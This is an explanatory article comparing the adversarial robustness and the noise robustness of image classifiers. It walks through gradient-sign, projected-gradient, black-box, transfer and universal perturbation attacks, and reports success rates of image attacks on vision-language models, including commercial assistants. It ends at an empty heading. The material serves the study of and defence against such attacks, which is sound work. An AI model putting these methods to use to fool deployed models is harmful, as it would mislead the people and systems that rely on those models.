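# Adversarial Robustness and Noise Robustness: Perturbations Tailored to a Neural Network Compared with Noise That Ignores It

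## How an image classifier works and where it errs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "aeroplane" or "cat". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long formulas built in layers. A training procedure fits the adjustable numbers in the formula, called weights, to a large set of labelled pictures. A slight change to a picture can make a trained classifier err. The change can be random noise, such as a camera adds in poor light, which has nothing to do with the classifier. It can also be an adversarial perturbation, which somebody finds by searching for a change that makes this particular network err. A network can have a lot of tolerance for random noise (noise robustness) and almost none for adversarial perturbations (adversarial robustness).

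Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained a small network to tell aeroplanes from cats. For one aeroplane picture that the network labelled correctly, they computed a change that moved no colour value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network labelled the changed picture a cat, although a person sees no real difference between the two pictures. They also added random noise to the original picture in 2,000 separate trials, each time making the noise about ten times as large as the computed change (by a measure explained below). Noise that large is easy to see, but it changed the network's label in only four trials (0.2%).

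Many other pictures behaved like this aeroplane. Sutton and colleagues trained a separate network for each pair of classes in the dataset, and for the median pair, a computed change fooled the network on 90% of the test pictures it had classified correctly. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those vulnerable pictures. Noise five times as large as the computed change caused at least one error on only 2.6% of the pictures, and noise ten times as large did so on 41%. These networks are therefore not immune to noise, but a picture counted towards the 41% even if only one of its 2,000 perturbations caused an error. On two standard networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes, computed changes succeeded on 94% and 97% of pictures, while noise ten times as large caused at least one error on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable ones.

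A decade of work on defences has reduced the problem but not removed it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary classifier on the same dataset reaches 99.5% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The most robust classifier in that survey, trained specifically to withstand computed changes, reaches 93.6% on unaltered pictures and 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks that may change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the scale. For photographs in 1,000 classes, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a specially trained network whose accuracy falls from 79.7% to 62.3% when the attacks may change each value by half as much.

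### Pictures as points

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. The list is a vector x with d = 3,072 entries, or a point in a 3,072-dimensional space called the input space. Perturbing the picture means adding a second vector δ with the same number of entries, which moves the picture to another point, x + δ.

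Most of the evidence on robustness comes from three datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 greyscale pixels. CIFAR-10, the source of the aeroplane, has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, and *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* trained one network on 1.3 million of them, in 1,000 classes. Networks usually receive ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, so d = 150,528.

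Comparing the sizes of two perturbations requires a measure of size, called a norm. Two norms matter most here. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. In a picture with three pixels, the perturbation δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0.2) has an ℓ2 norm of √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.2. The perturbation (0.3, 0, 0) has the same ℓ2 norm but a larger ℓ∞ norm, 0.3, because it puts the whole change into one pixel.

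The two norms stay close together with three pixels but not with thousands. A perturbation that changes every entry of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74. A claim that a network withstands perturbations "of size 0.5" therefore means little without a stated norm.

### The length of random noise

Gaussian noise is the most common random perturbation in this literature. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) includes it among its common corruptions because it can appear in low-light photographs. To generate it, we draw each entry of δ independently from a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation σ sets the curve's width, and about two thirds of the draws fall between −σ and σ.

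The typical ℓ2 length of such a perturbation is σ√d. The square of each entry averages σ², so the sum of d such squares averages dσ², and the typical length is the square root of that. When d is large, individual samples have nearly this length because high and low draws cancel out over so many entries. The length varies by only about 0.7σ, whatever the dimension. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the numbers for σ = 0.1. A typical sample has a length of about 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. The variation around 5.54 is about 0.07, so nearly all noisy copies of a picture lie at almost the same distance from it, in a thin shell.

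| Dataset | Numbers per picture (d) | √d | Length of noise with σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 5.5 |
| ImageNet (224 × 224) | 150,528 | 388 | 38.8 |

This explains why noise that looks moderate pixel by pixel can have a very large ℓ2 norm. It also allows a fair comparison with computed changes. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) made this comparison early on with MNIST, reporting the size of a perturbation as its ℓ2 norm divided by √d, which is on the same scale as σ. Computed changes of size 0.063, or an ℓ2 norm of about 1.8, reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with σ = 1, or an ℓ2 norm of 28, left the digits hardly readable to a person, but 51% of them still received the right label.

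### Scores, loss and the input gradient

An image classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. A function called softmax usually turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the scores are 2 for "aeroplane", 1 for "bird" and 0 for "cat", softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier outputs "aeroplane".

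The loss is a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. If the picture shows an aeroplane, which the classifier gave a probability of about 0.67, the loss is about 0.41; if it shows a cat, the loss is about 2.41. Training works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss on the training pictures, and then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

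The same calculus applies to the picture. With the weights held fixed, we can compute how fast the loss rises as each of the picture's d numbers increases. These rates form the input gradient, a vector g with d entries. A small enough perturbation δ changes the loss by approximately the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ.

If g = (0.5, −1, 1) in the three-pixel picture, the perturbation (0.1, −0.2, 0.2) raises the loss by about 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.45. Reversing the sign of the middle entry gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.2), which has the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms but raises the loss by only about 0.05, because the second and third contributions cancel. The first perturbation points along the gradient, so no other perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 raises the approximate loss by more. Someone who knows the gradient can choose that direction, whereas random noise can only land near it by chance.

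Sutton and colleagues attacked the aeroplane this way. They computed the input gradient, tried 256 evenly spaced step lengths between 0 and 5 along it, and kept the shortest step that changed the network's answer. (With only two classes, the network needed a single output between 0 and 1, and they used a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy.) They searched in only one direction, and a shorter change may well work in another, so the distances they report are upper bounds on the smallest change needed.

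### The decision boundary and the error set

The classifier assigns a class to every point in the input space, including the vast majority that look like static. These assignments divide the space into regions, one or more for each class. Regions of different classes meet at a decision boundary, where the two highest scores are tied. If the scores are weighted sums of the pixel values, the boundary between two classes is flat, but in a neural network it can bend. A perturbation changes the network's answer exactly when it moves the image across a decision boundary into another class's region.

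The new answer is an error if it differs from the correct label. Ford and colleagues define the error set as all the points that the classifier gets wrong. If test accuracy is 95%, then 5% of the unaltered test pictures lie in the error set. Test accuracy does not measure how close the other 95% are to the error set.

The decision boundary can lie very close to a correctly classified image. Ford and colleagues took a photograph of a panda that an ImageNet network labelled correctly and added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08. The noisy copies lay at a distance of about 31 from the original, and the network labelled only 0.1% of them as a miniature poodle. A search then found an image at a distance of 0.024 that the network labelled as an indri, a kind of lemur. The boundary is therefore more than a thousand times closer to the panda than the typical noisy copy is. When Ford and colleagues drew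 a flat slice through the input space containing the panda, one error from noise and one error from a search, the boundary in the slice looked almost straight, though other slices were more complicated.

The errors that a search finds occupy whole regions rather than isolated points. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) added Gaussian noise to adversarial images in 125 experiments and counted how many kept the same wrong label. Only noise considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation moved the images completely out of the wrong region. The region around the original image was even more stable.

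Both kinds of robustness are properties of the error set. Adversarial robustness depends on how far the error set is from a picture, while corruption robustness, which includes noise robustness, depends on the share of corrupted copies that fall inside the set. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe adversarial robustness as worst-case performance and corruption robustness as average-case performance. The next two sections define them exactly.

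### When the label survives the change

All of this assumes that the perturbed picture still shows what the original showed. Ford and colleagues make this assumption explicitly for both random noise and computed changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) states it formally as O(x + δ) = O(x) for every δ whose norm is at most ε, where O(x) is the label people would give to x and the budget ε is the largest perturbation allowed. When the assumption fails, a network that keeps its correct answer for the original picture gets the perturbed one wrong.

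They show that it does fail. Altering 20 pixels of an MNIST digit turned a "3" into what people read as a "5". In a larger trial, they looked for small changes to 100 digits that would make people switch labels, counting a success only when more than 70% of the people agreed on the new label. An automated method that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 succeeded on 21% of the digits, and changes made by hand with a limit of 0.4 succeeded on 88%. One network was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade pictures, because the guarantee held even for changes that had turned one digit into another.

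Whether an image keeps its true label depends on more than the size of the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an ℓ2 distance of 19 from the original. Random noise of the same length has a σ of about 0.05 on a 224 by 224 image, so the goldfinch remains clearly visible. Heavy noise also calls into question the assumption that the label survives. The MNIST digits under σ = 1 did not turn into other digits, but they became so hard to read that they may have had no label left.

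This problem is smaller at commonly used budgets, but it still occurs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8/255 per value and showed people the pictures that had fooled it. People no longer recognized a horse in one picture that had originally shown one. The researchers estimate that about 10% of the attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels, which would put human accuracy on this test near 90%. Their human study was small, and attacks on specially trained networks seem to mislead people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Still, it seems fairer to compare the 75.28% in Bunzel's survey with a ceiling of roughly 90% than with 100%. The panda example doesn't have this problem, since nobody would mistake the panda for a lemur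 at a distance of 0.024.

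## Perturbations computed from the network they are meant to defeat

An adversarial perturbation is a solution, usually an approximate one, to a search problem. The search can fix the size of the change and look for the most damage:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label and ε is the budget. Alternatively, the search can fix the damage and look for the smallest change that does it:

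minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ with f(x + δ) ≠ y

Here f(x) is the network's label for the picture x. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) treats both as versions of one general problem. In most applications the perturbed picture must also be valid, with every value between 0 and 1.

Finding the smallest perturbation that causes an error gives more information about a picture than maximising the loss within a fixed size limit. If that perturbation has a norm of 0.02, an error is possible at every limit of 0.02 or more and at no smaller limit. Maximising the loss is easier, because the input gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises and the size limit is simple to enforce.

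The loss is a good but imperfect proxy for the error. With ten classes, the network is certainly right if it gives the correct class a probability above one half (a loss below 0.69), and certainly wrong if that probability is below one tenth (a loss above 2.30), because some other class must then have a higher probability. Between those values, whether the network is right depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability.

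Both formulas accept any wrong label. A targeted search demands a particular one, such as "cat", and so has fewer solutions to choose from.

### Adversarial robustness as a number

The adversarial robustness of a network f at budget ε is the probability that a randomly drawn picture x, with correct label y, satisfies f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Because δ = 0 is always within the budget, adversarial robustness cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. The 75.28% in Bunzel's survey is an estimate of this probability for ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

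*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead uses the ℓ2 norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, averaged over all pictures. This measure needs no choice of budget, but it can rank networks differently than accuracy at a fixed budget does. Suppose network A withstands any change smaller than 0.04 on every picture, while network B withstands 0.01 on half the pictures and 0.09 on the other half. B has the larger average distance (0.05 against 0.04), but at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, A scores 100% and B scores 50%.

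Neither number follows from ordinary accuracy. Fawzi and colleagues show this with artificial pictures that contain either one vertical or one horizontal bright line. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the vertical pictures, by an amount a, and darker by the same amount in the horizontal ones. A classifier can therefore get every picture right by adding up the pixels. With 5 by 5 pixels and a = 0.01, the vertical pictures sum to 5.25 and the horizontal ones to 4.75, so a threshold of 5 separates them. Darkening each pixel of a vertical picture by slightly more than 0.01 then changes the answer, though the line is as visible as before. No linear classifier that gets all of these pictures right has a larger average distance. Conversely, a classifier that always gives the same answer withstands every perturbation but can't tell the two kinds of picture apart.

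Adversarial robustness is hard to measure because a failed search for errors is only weak evidence that there are none, since a better search might find one. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value. A guarantee requires showing that the network gives the same label to every picture in a ball, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note takes an enormous amount of computation in high dimensions.

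### The first searches

Szegedy and colleagues stated the minimising version of the problem for neural networks in 2013, with a chosen wrong label as the target. They could not solve it directly, so they replaced it with an easier problem. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes this as minimising c times the squared ℓ2 norm of δ plus the loss measured against the wrong label, where c is a constant. Raising c makes the change smaller, but if c is too large the original label may survive. Szegedy and colleagues used a general-purpose optimisation method called L-BFGS to solve the easier problem for different values of c, looking for the value that gave the smallest successful change.

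The method worked reliably, and on ImageNet the altered photographs looked the same as the originals. This was surprising because random noise about 16 times as large had done less harm on MNIST.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that adversarial examples fool neural networks because the networks behave too much like linear formulas. When a linear formula has thousands of inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. Researchers had at first suspected that the networks were too irregular, with outputs that change so sharply that errors sit in tiny pockets all around the correct answers.

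### How thousands of tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier sorts CIFAR-10 pictures into two classes, aeroplanes and cats. It multiplies each of a picture's 3,072 values by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get a score. It labels the picture "aeroplane" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative. Suppose also that every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and that one aeroplane picture has a score of 2. We may change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031.

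To lower the score as much as possible, we subtract 0.031 from every value whose weight is positive and add 0.031 to every value whose weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.031 × 0.1, or about 0.0031. All 3,072 contributions have the same sign, so together they lower the score by about 9.6, from 2 to −7.6. The classifier now labels the image "cat" by a wide margin. A change of 0.0065 per value, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, would have been enough to bring the score to zero.

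If each value instead changes by the same 8/255 in a direction chosen by coin toss, each contribution is still 0.0031 in size, but about half of them raise the score and half lower it. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0031 × √3,072, or about 0.17. To change the classification from aeroplane to cat, the sum would have to be more than 11 standard deviations from the mean, which has a probability below one in 10²⁸. The random and matched perturbations have the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and differ only in how their signs relate to the weights.

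Not all the signs need to match. If a share p of them match, the score falls by 9.6 × (2p − 1), so 61% is enough to change the answer. Signs chosen by coin toss match 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. A perturbation made for somewhat different weights could therefore still work.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of ε can shift the score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. The shift grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by ε = 0.25, in a direction set by the sign of its weight, raised the error rate to 99%. People can still read the digits after a change of that size because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white.

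### The gradient sign and projected gradient methods

A neural network has no single list of weights connecting its inputs to its score, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the input gradient g instead. For a very small change δ to one picture, the loss changes by about the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. Their fast gradient sign method sets δ = ε × sign(g), where sign(g) replaces each entry of g with +1 or −1 according to its sign. The method computes the loss for the picture, works backwards through the layers to obtain g, and adds δ to the picture. If g = (0.5, −1, 1) and ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the estimated loss rises by 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.25. This is the largest estimated rise possible when no entry may change by more than ε (an ℓ∞ limit).

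This method takes a single gradient computation, whereas the 2013 method needed a long optimisation for every picture. With ε = 0.25, it made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test digits, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

The success of a method as crude as the gradient sign method supports the linear explanation, but that explanation is only approximate. Many networks consist of many linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different pieces, and that a network is markedly less linear along the gradient sign direction than along random ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that the network is still approximately linear over distances larger than a single piece, and that the smallest adversarial perturbation points nearly along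 the gradient. The linear explanation therefore seems to give the right direction to search and to show why small changes add up, but it does not reliably predict how much the loss will change. *DeepFool* (2015), which searches for the smallest adversarial perturbation, finds smaller ones than the gradient sign method does.

Projected gradient descent deals with the bending by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. For an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows:

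1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the edge of the budget, and keep all values between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and perhaps start again from other random points.

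With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value that started at its original level reaches the edge after four steps in one direction. Further steps in that direction have no effect on it, but the other values can still change. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

In the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), one gradient sign step with a budget of 16/255 fooled the ImageNet network ResNet-50 on 49.2% of pictures, while ten smaller steps with the same total budget fooled it on 99.6%.

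A search of this kind could still stop at a weak perturbation and miss a much more damaging one elsewhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues checked this by running the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures. The searches ended at points far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, but their final losses were close together with no outliers. They concluded that other methods relying on gradients were unlikely to do much better. This doesn't rule out isolated errors that gradients do not lead to, and a longer search with more starts can still find more errors. On an MNIST network trained to resist perturbations, measured accuracy fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.

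### Searching with the answers alone

All of these methods need access to the network's weights, called white-box access, because they compute the gradient by working backwards through the network. A company that offers a classifier over the internet normally keeps the weights secret, but its customers can submit pictures and see the answers.

An attacker can estimate the gradient if the network's answers include probabilities. The attacker raises one value of the picture by 0.01, submits the picture again, and divides the change in the loss by 0.01 to approximate one entry of g. A full estimate takes 3,072 additional submissions for a CIFAR-10 picture and 150,528 for an ImageNet one, and the attack may take many steps. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) reduced the work by testing only a few pixels in each round and using their effects to decide what to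 change next. Wang and colleagues distinguish such score-based methods from decision-based ones, which use only the final label and therefore get less information from each submission.

Hiding a network's weights slows the search for a perturbation, but one found by querying the network for its outputs is as tailored to that network as one found using its gradients.

### Transfer to other networks

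An attacker can also compute a perturbation on a different network, the source, without using the target network, and hope that it works on the target too. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations transferred between networks of different designs, and even between networks trained on sets with no pictures in common.

The linear explanation makes this transfer less surprising than it would be if errors were scattered pockets peculiar to each network. Networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, and in the example above a perturbation needed to match only 61% of the signs. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the explanation by computing perturbations on a neural network and giving the altered digits to a linear classifier as well. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A third classifier, designed to respond only near particular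 points, chose the same wrong digit as the neural network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. Similar linear behaviour therefore seems to explain much of the transfer, though not all of it.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the function a network computes from how it computes it. Two networks can give the same output for every picture but represent the picture differently inside; for example, one representation may be a rotated version of the other. A perturbation of the picture must then affect both networks equally, but a perturbation added directly to the first network's internal representation generally fails when added to the second's. If the rotation is random and the representation has H entries, the harm to the second network, as a fraction of the harm to the first, averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√H,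 or about 4% for H = 512.

The same pattern appeared in ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Perturbations of the pictures worked about as well on the other networks as on the network they were computed from, but perturbations of internal layers mostly did not. These conditions favoured transfer because the networks were nearly identical and the perturbation budgets were at least 0.25 per value.

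Perturbations transfer much less reliably between less similar networks. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on adversarial perturbations. It correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures and 50.0% of pictures perturbed by a seven-step search on its own weights. When the same search used an independently trained copy, the original network's accuracy was 64.2%. When the search used a copy with ordinary training, the original network's accuracy was 86.0%, nearly the same as on unaltered pictures.

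Wang and colleagues compared many search methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, computing all perturbations on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the percentage of altered pictures that each network got wrong. VGG-16 is a convolutional network like ResNet-50, while ViT is a transformer, which has a very different design.

| Search method | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
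| One gradient sign step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| Momentum and neighbouring gradients | 99.6 | 70.8 | 31.9 |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubles the success rate on the source but lowers it on both targets. The longer search apparently exploits details of ResNet-50 that the other networks lack. The last two methods smooth out such details by accumulating gradients from earlier steps (momentum) or by also using the average gradient at nearby points. They are no less successful on the source and far more successful on the targets. The percentages count all wrong answers, so some of the 7.5% for ViT may be mistakes it would have made without the perturbation.

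Perturbations vary in how specific they are to the network they were computed from, depending partly on the search objective. A search that uses only that network's loss produces a perturbation that fits the network closely.

### One perturbation for most pictures

A perturbation can also be specific to a picture, because the gradient differs between pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked in *Universal adversarial perturbations* whether one fixed perturbation could change a network's answer on most pictures.

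Their method starts with a perturbation v of zero and goes through a set of training pictures. If adding v already changes the label of a picture, the method moves on. Otherwise, it finds the smallest further change that pushes the picture across the decision boundary, adds that change to v, and shrinks v if it exceeds the budget. It goes through the pictures repeatedly until v changes enough of the labels.

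"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet pictures to compute a single perturbation for each network. It changed each pixel value by at most 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see. When added to 50,000 other pictures, the perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on which of the six networks was tested. A perturbation computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than the number of classes, still changed more than 30% of the labels that one network gave to new pictures.

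Universal perturbations also transfer between networks. A perturbation computed on one of the six networks changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of the labels when tried on each of the other five. The one computed on VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on every other network.

Anyone can add a universal perturbation to a picture without knowing the picture or doing any further computation, just as they can add noise. But a universal perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 (about 7.8 when pixel values run from 0 to 1) changed 85% of the labels given by the network CaffeNet, while random vectors of the same norm changed only 10%.

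Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain the gap by how decision boundaries line up around different pictures. For many pictures, they computed the smallest adversarial perturbation, which points straight at the nearest boundary, and found that these directions were strongly correlated. A random vector from the space spanned by the 100 most important directions, again with a norm of 2,000, changed nearly 38% of the labels on new pictures. Restricting the random choice to this space made it almost four times as effective, and choosing the best combination of directions accounted for the rest of the gap.

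### Vision-language models

Recent work has moved from classifiers to vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. Some of these models describe a picture, and others score how well a caption fits it.

An attacker with access to the weights can also fool vision language models. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four openly available models through the vision encoder, the part that turns the picture into numbers for the language part. The encoder contains at most 18% of each model's weights. When each pixel value could change by at most 0.05, at least 93% of the altered pictures received a description that another language model judged to differ in meaning from the original. Making a model describe a particular unrelated picture instead was much harder, and succeeded between 2% and 41% of the time under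 the same limit.

Transfer again varies widely. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports a test in which models had to find the right caption for a picture. Perturbations computed on the model ALBEF by projected gradient descent succeeded about 95% of the time against ALBEF but only 22% to 34% of the time against three other models. A method designed for transfer had higher success rates against commercial systems that describe pictures, about 67% on GPT-4o and 68% on Claude-3.5. In that test, an attack counted as successful if the description's measured similarity to the picture fell below a set level.

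*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports a lower success rate, about 55%, for perturbations computed on several vision encoders and used against large vision-language models, and *DarkLLM* (2026) reports 19% on captioning. The two papers use different budgets, models and definitions of success, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. Holding the method fixed gives a more informative comparison, and *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) finds that success still depends on which model is the source and which is the target.

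Gupta and colleagues suggest that some pictures optimised to control one such model fail on others because each model's language part receives a different internal representation of the picture. In their experiments, altered pictures did transfer when the two models' representations had a similar geometry.

### What tailoring requires

A perturbation is tailored to a network if somebody used that network's weights, gradients or outputs to choose it. By this definition, a transferred perturbation is tailored to its source network but not to its target. It can defeat the target if the two networks have learned similar functions, but may have almost no effect if they have not, as with the ordinary copy in the tests by Mądry and colleagues. A universal perturbation is tailored to a network but not to the particular image it alters.

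Whether a perturbation is adversarial therefore depends on how someone chose it, not on its effect on one network. If someone found it through a search that used some network's responses, it is adversarial, even when it later defeats a network that the search never used. Model-agnostic noise comes from a distribution that nobody adjusted to the network under test.

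## Robustness to noise chosen without regard to the network

Measuring robustness to model-agnostic noise requires no search, but it does require a set of corruptions and a decision about how much each one counts. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave the usual definition in 2019 and set it beside a formula for adversarial robustness:

corruption robustness = E over c ~ C of P(f(c(x)) = y)

adversarial robustness = min over ‖δ‖ < b of P(f(x + δ) = y)

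P is the probability over randomly drawn pictures x with correct labels y. C is a set of corruptions, and c(x) is the picture x after corruption c from that set. E is an average over the corruptions, with weights that approximate their real-world frequencies. The constant b is the budget, written ε in the previous section. Suppose 10% of a camera's pictures are foggy and the other 90% are blurred. If a network labels 50% of the foggy pictures and 80% of the blurred ones correctly, its corruption robustness is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 80% = 77%.

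Hendrycks and Dietterich call the perturbations in the second formula "classifier-tailored" because the minimum depends on the network f, and a different δ may do the most damage to a different network. In the first formula, the corruptions and their weights stay the same whichever network we test. They use the term "classifier-agnostic" in defining a third quantity, perturbation robustness, which is the probability that a small general change leaves the network's answer the same, whether or not it was right. ResNet-18 did badly on this measure. When a picture gradually changed in scale, the network's answer changed between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time.

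Read literally, the formula for adversarial robustness uses a single δ for all pictures, because the minimum is outside the probability. It would therefore measure resistance to universal perturbations. The usual measure lets the attacker choose a new δ for each picture, and it can be much lower. Suppose four pictures each have exactly one perturbation that fools the network, and these perturbations are all different. Any single perturbation leaves at least three pictures correctly labelled, so the literal formula gives 75%, but the usual measure gives 0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich were describing a popular notion in passing and probably meant the usual measure.

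The formula for corruption robustness is hard to apply for a different reason, because nobody knows how often each corruption occurs in the real world. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, found that clear formal definitions of robustness were lacking outside the adversarial field. They suggest treating corrupted pictures as rare samples from the same world as ordinary ones, such as a street sign in a Florida snowstorm. A robustness test then deliberately includes far more of these rare pictures than the network would normally encounter. On this view, a benchmark score measures how well a network performs in rare conditions and doesn't predict its everyday accuracy.

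### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich put the definition into practice with ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted copies of the ImageNet validation photographs. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

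Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise resembles salt-and-pepper noise in colour. Each type of corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Where possible, the corruption varies at random between photographs, so each one gets a different fog pattern, for example. The rules discourage training on these corruptions because that would make a network look more robust than it is.

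Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. For each type of corruption, we add up the network's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet. The result is the corruption error, and its average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For example, if a network has error rates of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% under fog, and AlexNet has 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the network's corruption error for fog is 250/350, or 71%. The mCE measures error relative to AlexNet, not the percentage of corrupted pictures a network gets wrong, so a network worse than AlexNet scores above 100%.

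A network can lower its mCE by being more accurate on all pictures, corrupted or not. The relative mCE removes this effect by subtracting the error rate on unaltered pictures at each severity. If that rate is 24% for the network in the example and 44% for AlexNet, the relative corruption error is (250 − 120)/(350 − 220), or 100%. Fog raises both networks' error rates by the same amount on average, although the network in the example still makes fewer errors in fog than AlexNet does.

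Something close to this happened with real networks. The table gives results from Hendrycks and Dietterich, all in percent.

| Network | Error on unaltered pictures | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error on unaltered images nearly halved, but the accuracy lost to corruption did not shrink. The later and larger networks in the table improved on both measures.

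The mean corruption error (mCE) is a poor measure of noise robustness because it gives 15 corruption types equal weight, regardless of how often they occur in the real world, and only three of them are noise. A network could improve its mCE by getting better only at blur and weather. Corruption error also differs between types. For ResNet-50, it is 80% for Gaussian noise, 89% for frosted glass and 57% for brightness.

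### Where current models stand

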